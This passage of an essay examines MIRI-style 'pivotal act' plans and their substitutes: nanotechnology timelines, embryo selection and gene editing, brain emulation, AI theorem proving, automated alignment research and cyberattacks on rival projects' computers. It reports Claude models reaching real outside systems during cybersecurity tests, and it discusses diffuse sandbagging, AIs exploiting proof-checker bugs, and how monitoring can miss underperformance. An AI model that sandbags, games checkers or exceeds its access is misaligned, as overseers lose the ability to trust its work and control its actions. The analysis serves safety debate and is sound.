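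Delays of this length could help safety researchers, but they are far too short for a nanotechnology programme that takes years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

*AI 2040* describes such an agreement, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The extra ten years are enough time for a very different kind of nanotechnology programme. By the formula above, people could finish a 25-year programme in a decade even if AI could not speed up 40% of it, as long as the rest ran a thousand times faster. If weaker AIs made the rest only ten times faster, the share that AI could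 not speed up could still be as high as 33%.

But the deal would remove the lead that a pivotal act depends on. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the best. Only covert projects remain behind, and one of these has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, compared with some 200 million worldwide. The agreement and its inspectors would stop people from building dangerous AI, which MIRI's plan relied on the nanofactory to do.

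Physical technology would keep advancing in the meantime. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, note that its economy would still roughly double every year. If nanotechnology arrived in such a world, it would probably arrive in many places and over several years. MIRI's researchers expected that under those conditions it would give nobody a decisive advantage. A treaty would therefore make nanotechnology more likely to be ready in time, but much less useful for a world-securing act by a single group.

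The treaty might not last. One reader took the scenario to mean that the treaty would eventually fall apart, but that the delay would still be valuable because alignment research could get ahead in the meantime. Another reader thought that a government convinced of the danger would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave superintelligence in private hands. A government project could pay for far better laboratories than a company could, but other countries would also have more reason to race against it.

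### Past forecasts and present ones

Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to arrive before self-improving AI. In a 1999 message to an online mailing list, he predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself, and gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He therefore wanted to build AI as quickly as possible, to save people from nanotechnology. Two decades later he saw AI as a threat and hoped that nanotechnology would protect people from it.

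The Nanofactory Collaboration was also far too optimistic. Its schedule, which titotal reproduces, called for nanofactories to be on sale by 2030. The group had so little money that its failure is weak evidence of what a well-funded project could do. Still, neither Yudkowsky nor the Collaboration gives a reason to expect nanotechnology sooner than specialists now predict.

The nanotechnology researcher who wrote in 2022 was much more cautious, giving a median date of 2110 if the technology is feasible at all. The researcher put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4–5%, or only 1–2% without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The researcher guessed that the field had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so arrival by 2110 would require much faster progress.

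This forecast is compatible with MIRI's much higher numbers because MIRI assumed a project that nobody has started. That project would spend $10 billion over 25 years, or $400 million a year, while the researcher put well-directed spending at $10 million to $100 million a year. Most of that went to work with scanning probes, which the researcher did not consider the most promising approach. The researcher was also thinking of cheap, fast factories for a wide range of products, which is a more demanding goal than machines on par with biology.

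One reader found even 1–2% "astonishingly high", arguing that no existing research programme leads to such factories by 2040 and that neither profit nor an arms race is pushing anyone to start one. The researcher replied that it is hard to justify near-certainty about anything so poorly understood. The researcher was mainly imagining that the factories might arrive early with help from an AI that was not yet transformative but could speed up the relevant science.

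Forecasts of AI have also been wrong, but recently they have moved earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

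By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and took it to mean that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

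If these forecasts are even roughly right, very capable AI will almost certainly come before nanotechnology. The single-task plan then depends on how long the AI would take to build nanotechnology, which we cannot learn from forecasts about human engineers. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has tried to estimate this time for any such technology, and it could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy. It suggests defining the technology exactly, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need.

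Epoch AI notes that this kind of analysis has sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI also says that such work is better at showing what engineers could build than at predicting when they will, and the date is essential for a pivotal act.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagree about how long it would take to build a specialised automated laboratory, and their answers are the closest thing to an estimate of how long nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky's two-year limit falls between them. After the laboratory was built, the AI would still have to use it to develop the machines.

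## Biological tasks as substitutes

A group that could not build a nanofactory before its rivals caught up might give its AI a biological task instead. Cells already contain working molecular machines, so there is much less doubt that the technology is possible. But the task would still have to end the acute risk period, or change it as much as uploading a team of researchers would, within a lead of at most two years. The AI should be able to do it without learning much about human minds, since that was a large part of nanotechnology's appeal. The same ability should not give its owners, or anyone who steals it, a new way to cause a catastrophe. Designed cells, enhanced people and emulated brains each fail at least one of these requirements.

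### Designed cells and protein machines

Designed cells could do some of the jobs that MIRI's researchers gave to diamondoid machines. They can copy themselves from cheap ingredients and make proteins, drugs and some materials in bulk. Designed proteins can also work inside living tissue, which helps with tasks involving the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation E11 Bio makes neurons in a mouse produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Each combination acts as a label, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap in the image. The labels made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as older single-colour methods.

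Cells cannot do jobs that need great heat or fast electronics. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, far above the temperature that any protein survives, and a data centre is dry and contains nothing for a cell to eat. A designed microbe therefore could not melt the world's GPUs. It also could not make the fast computers that emulated researchers would need.

The main advantage of using biology is that it would save time. The developers would start from organisms that already work, so they would have much less to invent than in the par-biology programme for which MIRI's researchers allowed 25 years. Laboratories can often test a modified cell within weeks. The AI could also do most of the design knowing only chemistry and cell biology, much as Yudkowsky wanted.

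No peaceful use of designed cells would stop another group from training an AI. Arbital lists curing cancer among events that are not pivotal, and better crops or materials would belong there too. Designed cells matter to the single-task plan mainly as tools for changing or mapping brains. An AI generally skilled at designing organisms could also design dangerous ones, which would spread without any factory. The operators would have to guard its designs about as closely as a nanofactory, but the designs would give them much less protection from rivals.

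### Choosing embryos

Enhancing human intelligence could be pivotal if the gain were large enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, studied one of the simplest genetic methods. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced the work, which Carl Shulman had co-written while a research fellow there. A couple using in vitro fertilisation has several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of each, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

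gain = σ × e(n),

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos. The factor e(n) is how far the best of n embryos typically lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that σ is 7.5 IQ points. This is an idealised figure, as a short calculation shows. Siblings differ by only about half of the genetic variation in a population, so a predictor that explains a share r² of the variation in IQ gives

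σ = 15 × √(r²/2).

To get 7.5 points, the predictor would have to explain half of all variation in IQ, including the part that comes from upbringing and chance. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, cites a real predictor that explains a little over 12%. The expected gains in IQ points are:

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Predictor explaining 12% |
|---|---|---|
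| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Even the last column is too optimistic. Part of the predictors' accuracy comes from differences between families, such as the parents' education, which do not help to distinguish siblings. Couples also rarely have more than about ten embryos. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the ceiling for ten embryos at 9 points, because the DNA variants the predictors use explain only about a third of the variation in test scores. Selecting with the best predictor of 2016 would have gained about 3 points.

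Arbital's list of non-pivotal events includes an expensive way to add 5 IQ points that doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart. A single round of embryo selection comes close to this, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten for five generations could ideally add up to 65 points. This would take over a century if each generation had to grow up and have children. If laboratories could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could produce the generations in dishes within a few years, but the final child would still need about 25 years to grow up and become a researcher.

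### Editing genes

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) aims for much larger gains. His goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He believes humanity needs such people to solve the philosophical problems behind AI alignment. He says the numbers in his summary table are made up.

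His preferred method is to make a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence, and grow a baby from it. Laboratories might do this by editing stem cells or by choosing the best chromosomes from several. If a genetic predictor explains 12% of the variation in intelligence, raising the predicted score by ten standard deviations raises actual intelligence by about a third as much, or 50 IQ points. For a child of average parents, that is less than halfway to his target, so the rest would have to come from better predictors, stronger selection or unusually gifted parents.

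The main obstacle is that a cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, as well as the right genes, to develop into a healthy baby. Nobody knows how to set these marks reliably in an edited cell. Benson-Tilsen also admits that the child cannot consent and that this is the most politically contentious method on his list.

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But many of the relevant genes take effect in childhood, the editing tools damage DNA, and many brain cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit on the gain is therefore two or three standard deviations. In principle that could still be pivotal, since about one person in 30,000 is four standard deviations above average, and some 250,000 people alive today could therefore reach seven if they gained three. In practice they would probably gain less than most people,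 because they already have more of the helpful variants.

Electrical implants are even further from producing large gains. Benson-Tilsen thinks they would probably need more than a million connections to improve problem-solving much, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record from. In 2026 he still favoured the genetic route for future children and saw no faster method that was likely to work.

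An AI could do much of this work without understanding thought. The genetic predictors only match DNA to test scores, so an AI can improve them without knowing why a variant helps. This avoids the worry about studying minds better than designing brain improvements from first principles would. It is harder to avoid when editing adults, because the AI would have to judge which variants still matter in a mature brain and foresee mental side effects. The group would also need months or years to find out whether treated volunteers had become better researchers, so even the fastest form of enhancement would be difficult to finish within a two-year lead. Any method that starts with an embryo would miss the deadline by decades.

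Some smarter people might use their abilities to build dangerous AI sooner instead of making AI safe. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) expected enhancement to reduce the risk overall, but he asked for counterarguments and said he might still talk himself out of working on it. His expectation is more plausible if enhancement arrives while a halt on AI is in force, because the new researchers would have time to think before anyone could act on their discoveries.

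### Enhancement without a task-directed AGI

MIRI now hopes for that order of events. In early 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that humanity should pursue enhancement first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

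In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call for an international halt and treat enhancing human intelligence as a possible way forward afterwards. Neither the book nor MIRI's strategy relies on a task-directed AGI for this. Enhancement would now have to come before an aligned AI instead of after it, and governments would have to keep the world safe in the meantime.

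Soares preferred enhancement to an eventual return to AI research because regulators would find it hard to judge when an AI had become safe enough to build. He considered enhancement less risky and its success easier to recognise. People at MIRI disagreed about how much hope to place in it.

The halt would have to be long. If the remaining laboratory problems took ten years to solve and the children took 25 years to grow up, the first genetically enhanced researchers would start work 35 years from now. One reader of the announcement objected that uploading and serious enhancement were many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. Another thought researchers should start on uploading before any halt, because the halt might be short or fragile. The second reader also suggested that the last AIs built before a halt could speed up the work, especially if developers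 made them superhuman at neuroscience and little else. Enhancement would then involve AI again, and developers would face much of the difficulty of building a brilliant but narrow system.

### Scanning a brain

Whole-brain emulation would have the largest effect of the biological candidates. Once one emulation worked, its operators could copy it and run the copies faster than any living person thinks. They could get fifty good researchers by scanning one, though all fifty would share the same blind spots.

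Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An AI developer could make such an imitation of an alignment researcher today, but would have little reason to trust it more than any other language model.

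To make an emulation, researchers first have to map the brain's connections. They harden the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. At 30 nanometres per slice, a human brain would yield about three million slices. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain, so a volunteer would have to be dead already or die during the procedure.

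The largest finished wiring maps are of small animals. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the complete wiring of one male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The best mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of tissue with more than half a billion connections. Princeton University (2025) reported that researchers had recorded the same mouse's neurons while it watched video clips, so they had, unusually, both the activity and the wiring from a single animal.

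| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten whole nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts had checked only 104 of the human sample's roughly 16,000 cells when the data came out, and spent over three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. AI is already reducing this work. The newest tracing software makes about a tenth as many errors as earlier programs, and a very capable AI could probably do all the checking itself.

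The physical work would remain. Scanning one human brain in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and scanning it in one year would take 300,000. Before compression, the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm to $100 for young zebrafish, but at $100 per neuron a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. E11 Bio (2024) expected that mapping even one mouse brain with current electron microscopes would cost more than the Human Genome Project. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, told Zimmer (2025) that mapping the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" at present.

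Other microscopes might be faster. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, spreading the neurons far enough apart for ordinary light to resolve them. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take one microscope nearly 900,000 years, or 90,000 microscopes about ten years. X-ray beams can already scan a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years, but too coarsely to show individual synapses.

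No known physical limit prevents any of this. Preserved tissue does not decay, so laboratories can image it for as long as they like. A rich country with enough robots could build hundreds of thousands of microscopes. A company two years ahead of its rivals is much less likely to be able to build them, prepare a brain and finish the scan in time.

### From a map to a working mind

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they behave. Electron microscope images show little about the receptors at a synapse or the chemicals that change a neuron's response. Benson-Tilsen adds that researchers know something about what a neuron does within a second but very little about processes slower than five seconds, which thinking also depends on. An emulation that got these details wrong might be unable to learn, and so unable to do research.

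In small animals, researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording the living brain before they slice it, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. In people, the best probes have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. They would instead study flies and fish until they can predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the same rules to larger brains.

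AI is good at finding this kind of pattern, but it would need data from many animals whose wiring and activity have both been recorded, and there are very few. The field still has far to go, even with the fly. After the male fly's wiring was released, people posted videos of its "brain" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind them and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The system that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had memorized one track and made little use of its visual input. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

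The AI would also have to study minds more closely than scanning alone requires. Researchers normally test a brain model by comparing its activity and behaviour with the original's and adjusting the model until they match. For a human emulation, this means modelling a particular person in great detail. The AI in Arbital's example is not allowed to simulate whole human brains as test cases, which rules out the most informative test. It could practise on mice, and human operators could talk to the finished emulation to judge whether it was still the same person. But the first human emulation would still be an experiment on someone who might suffer if it failed.

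Computing would then limit how fast the emulation could run. The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe had 86 billion very simple neurons and used more than 14,000 GPUs. It ran at least 65 times slower than a living brain, so to reach 10,000 times normal speed it would have to be about 650,000 times faster. Their estimates for mouse neurons suggest how much hardware this might take. If a human neuron needs the same 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, fifty emulations at 10,000 times normal speed would need

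50 × 10,000 × 86 billion × (0.3 to 4 million) ≈ 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 operations per second.

At about 10^15 operations per second each, that is between 13 million and 170 million H100 chips working at full efficiency.

Adding more chips would not be enough, because the chips would also have to exchange signals quickly. Many signals in the brain take about a millisecond to pass from one neuron to the next. At 10,000 times normal speed, this delay shrinks to 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. Messages between servers in a data centre usually take longer. Slower emulations would avoid this problem but do less work. Fifty emulated researchers running at 100 times normal speed would complete 5,000 person-years of work in a year, a hundredth as much as in Yudkowsky's example.

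### How nanotechnology comes back in

These obstacles explain why the early proposals had an AI invent nanotechnology before scanning brains. Machines that copy themselves could replace the hundreds of thousands of microscopes. Very small ones might enter a living brain and record its activity, which no microscope can do for a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the tissue, as a speculative way around the limits on recording in mice. With one sensor per neuron, cubic sensors ten micrometres wide would fill about 7% of a human brain, while sensors one micrometre wide would fill less than 0.01%. Nanotechnology might also supply faster and more compact computers for the finished emulation.

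A group that chose emulation because it could not build nanotechnology might therefore need nanotechnology anyway, though not always the diamondoid kind. Protein labels already help with tracing, and designed proteins that light up when a neuron fires already record activity in animals. Better versions might supply some of what a human emulation lacks, but it would still be hard to get light into and out of the deep parts of the brain, and biology would help least with the computers.

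### The danger of understanding brains

Emulation research could also speed up development of the dangerous AI that the emulated researchers are supposed to prevent. Arbital lists a detailed brain scan among the possible catastrophes for this reason, and Benson-Tilsen worries that the harm might come before any emulation worked properly. A partial success could be a major advance toward AGI, and the resulting system could keep growing, unlike an enhanced person, whose brain size is limited by the skull.

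He also fears that an emulation would think well but have distorted values. The older structures deep in the brain, which strongly influence what people want, vary more in their biology than the cortex does and so are harder to model. Engineers who filled the gaps with whatever worked might get a clever mind that no longer shared the original person's values. In 2026 he remained sceptical of funding emulation, mainly because of the danger.

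Even an accurate emulation might not be safe. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's new strategy feared that a kind person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, could destroy everyone else by accident. Another replied that such a mind would be far better at avoiding mistakes, and proposed enhancing many people slowly so that none gained too much power over the others. The operators of a pivotal act could also run the emulations for a limited time, but they would need a way to stop minds thousands of times faster than the operators' own.

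The worry about brain-inspired AI has probably become less important since Yudkowsky wrote his list. Developers have built very capable systems without a map of the human brain, and many forecasters expect such systems to surpass human researchers soon by the same methods. If they do, knowledge of the cortex would save a rival little time. But the worry would matter more again under the long halt on ordinary AI research that MIRI now advocates, because brain research would be one of the few remaining routes to a dangerous AI. A treaty that allowed emulation would have to control brain scans and the models made from them, as well as chips.

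## Software tasks as substitutes

A group whose AI worked only on software would not need to slice tissue or build microscopes. It could test most programs within minutes or hours, so the work might fit into even a three-month lead. But software may not be powerful enough, since it is unclear how a program or a proof would keep other groups from building a catastrophic AI. The work may also be unsafe, because an AI that writes software is likely to know a good deal about computers and the people who use them.

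### Theorem proving

Proofs are probably the safest thing to ask of a powerful AI, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a file that spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A misaligned AI could refuse to find a proof, but a correctly working kernel would reject any attempted proof of a false theorem.

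In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pure theorem prover could save the world, without having to explain its theorems to anyone, building one would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He added that humanity would still be in danger, and that he did not know how to build even this AI without killing everybody. In the cautious version that Arbital describes, the operators throw each proof away once a machine has checked it. They learn only whether the AI found a proof, which is one bit per theorem. Over a hundred theorems, an AI trying to manipulate them would have only 100 bits to use, about as much as a dozen typed letters. According to Arbital, MIRI would make the design a research priority if a reader thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

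AI has since become very good at proving theorems. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of which had taken a single prompt (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to unpack an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

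In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread, but had accidentally improved a related bound. The company did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, released a proof that he and Claude had found together. It is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

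Volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in one day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their checks. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several programs by different people checked the steps, using a bare export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

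This care was partly a response to AI. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has never seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. The remedy was a new kind of checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers used two of these, and Breitner had just finished the first.

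People can therefore rely on mathematics from an AI they do not trust, even when it is beyond any human mathematician. This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2021, but it has not made the world safer. Arbital had already listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among events that would not be pivotal, and the proof gave Anthropic no means of stopping a competitor. Instead, the companies seem to have built on each other's results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline of the work, which starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a more general form of the hypothesis.

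Yudkowsky thinks the proof signals greater danger. He had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and he expects the same methods to make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including building better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. If he is right about the methods, progress in theorem proving shortens the time available for a world-securing task without providing a way to carry one out.

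Claude, the AI that arrived, is a general model rather than the shallow theorem prover that he had hoped might be safe. It also writes software and talks to people, so its knowledge is not confined to mathematics. The operators can trust its proofs because of the checkers, but the checkers don't make the rest of its behaviour safe.

An obvious candidate for a pivotal theorem is that a particular AI will never cause a catastrophe. The volunteers would first have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would give false confidence. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says and can write it in a few lines, but nobody can yet define "catastrophe" in terms of the numbers inside a neural network.

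It would also matter that nobody understood the proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and they think AI proofs have failed to do so. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In number theory this is a disappointment that later work may fix. It would be a bigger problem for developers relying on a safety theorem, because they would need to know which assumptions it rested on and whether those still held after they changed the AI.

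### Automated alignment research

Ngo proposed having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can, which would produce the missing knowledge directly. He thought developers could build AIs good enough to help with alignment before they built any that reasoned deeply enough that they would seize power. Yudkowsky considered this work more dangerous than designing nanosystems and denied that it has much in common with proving a chosen theorem.

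In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that events have favoured the optimists. AI became superhuman at one kind of research before it could act on its own across the wider world, and people can leave Claude working on their computers for weeks. Snider suggests that an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also work through the billions of features that researchers would like to identify inside neural networks. One reader replied that they suspected lasting alignment is considerably harder than the Riemann hypothesis and may be impossible, in which case a superhuman researcher might only report that nobody can do what its operators want. The reader thought the same AI would certainly be useful for building more capable AI.

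AI already does some of the routine work of safety research on a scale that people could not match. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. The company first used AI agents to find about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, in transcripts the agents had overlooked, when staff were assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing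 else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work.

Four known cases are too few to show how reliable the review was. If it caught only half of such incidents, it would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and might share whatever blind spot led them to misbehave. The company could run this test only because it already knew some of the answers, and most questions in alignment have no known answers to compare against. Researchers can try a new training method on today's models, but they cannot safely test what they most want to know, which is whether it will keep working on a much more capable AI that could gain by deceiving them.

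Snider mentions another difficulty while praising Claude's persistence. If Claude had told Alpöge that the problem was too hard, Snider doubts he would have noticed anything wrong. A proof checker can confirm an AI's proof, but it cannot find one that the AI chose not to look for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "diffuse sandbagging", or doing slightly worse than possible on many tasks, as a separate route to catastrophe, though the company judges that its safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcome.

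This kind of underperformance is hard to detect by counting. To notice that an AI's success rate has fallen by an amount d from a normal rate p, with an 80% chance of catching the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, reviewers need roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

tasks from before the drop and as many from after it. If the AI normally succeeds half the time and begins to succeed 45% of the time, n is about 1,600. The reviewers would also need a sample of work that they knew to be honest, which they would not have if the AI had held back from the start.

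Speed alone does not help either. Suppose that alignment would take A years at the present pace and that dangerous AI is B years away. If AI makes both kinds of research s times faster, the times become A/s and B/s, and whichever was going to come first still does. Alignment research comes first only if

(speed-up of alignment research) ÷ (speed-up of capabilities research) > A/B.

With twenty years of alignment work left and two years to do it in, AI would have to help alignment more than ten times as much as it helps capabilities. Forecasters estimated that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, but their estimate covers AI research in general and is not evidence that safety research gains more than the rest. Developers could change the ratio by assigning far more of their AI to alignment or by slowing their other work, and Snider's critic agreed that the proof would be better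 news if they did both.

A finished solution to alignment might still not end the acute risk period. Every developer, including careless ones, would have to use it, so it would have to be public and cheap. Otherwise the group that found it would have to use its aligned AI to stop the others, which would again require a pivotal act.

### Disabling rivals' computers

An attack on rival projects' computers would at least be aimed at the right target. It needs no new technology beyond the AI itself, and Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, includes it among the acts that people had seriously suggested to him or that would count as shutting other projects down by force. But a pivotal act of this kind has to reach every project that matters. If there are N of them and the attack disables each with probability p, independently of the others, then

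P(all disabled) = p^N.

With twenty projects and a 90% chance for each, the result is about 12%.

The chances would be worse against careful opponents. Companies keep backups off-site, and some of the most important systems are not connected to outside networks. Damaged software also leaves most of the hardware usable, and owners have spare machines in storage. An engineer who discussed the idea in 2022 compared it with Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its makers, probably two governments, had detailed knowledge of their one target, a machine that could tear itself apart, but the engineer estimated that they destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges.

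Even if the attack succeeded completely, its effects would last only until the victims restored their systems, perhaps within months. The group would then have to attack again, this time against people who expected it and had AI to help them defend themselves. The victims' governments would probably regard the first attack as an act of war or a serious crime, and the attackers' data centres would be easy to find. Another participant in the discussion concluded that the AI would need to defeat every country's armed forces, after which its owners would have to become a government or control one. The participant doubted that building an AI that could do all this safely would be much easier than solving alignment completely.

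The task also requires the knowledge that Yudkowsky wanted to keep from a limited AI. The AI would have to understand other people's computers, predict how human defenders would react and hide what it was doing. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers were wrong about which systems their AI could reach. During a real attack, a similar mistake could disable a hospital or a power grid. Software attacks are quick to prepare, but they need a great deal of alignment and gain less time than almost any other candidate.

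### Many parties instead of one

Critch agreed that if one group built a safe AGI and the world let every other project continue, one of the others would probably cause human extinction. But he denied that the first group should therefore plan to shut the others down. He argued that having such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other companies hear of it from former employees, fear for their property and safety, and race harder to build AGI first. The group has to hire people who are willing to act against the rest of the world, and as it grows, they begin to suspect one another. If the group ever gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use the AI before someone stops them.

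Critch thought humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, and objected only to AI companies making themselves responsible for doing so. He expected that, before AGI arrives, companies would develop abilities that would surprise influential outsiders, who could then help write and enforce regulations.

In the follow-up post, Critch called this a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies bring about a decisive change piece by piece. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices in many jurisdictions would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Critch did not claim that this would be sufficient, or that humanity would manage it, but thought that sharing the work would avoid the alarm a single institution would cause by attempting it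 alone.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening, and that a proposal can seem milder just because it is vague. This is a fair criticism of the immune system, which would need nearly as much power over other people's property as the nanomachines would, though more people would share control of it.

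Others on MIRI's side of the debate used gain-of-function research as a test of whether governments can coordinate. In some of this work, scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The danger is easy to understand, the industry behind it is small, and a pandemic has shown everyone what a new virus can do. The critics argued that if governments have not banned even this research, they are unlikely to restrain AI, which is more profitable and harder to understand. One critic thought that planning for one group to act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for the hostility it would cause. Critch answered that they were comparing the acts and ignoring how the intention to carry out such an act would affect the years before it.

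A commenter on the first post described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. A group with an unlimited amount of either would not need the other, but any real plan needs some of both, and more of one if it has less of the other. An AI could then contribute to a pivotal process by providing tools that let each side check whether the other is keeping its promises, which would make agreement easier.

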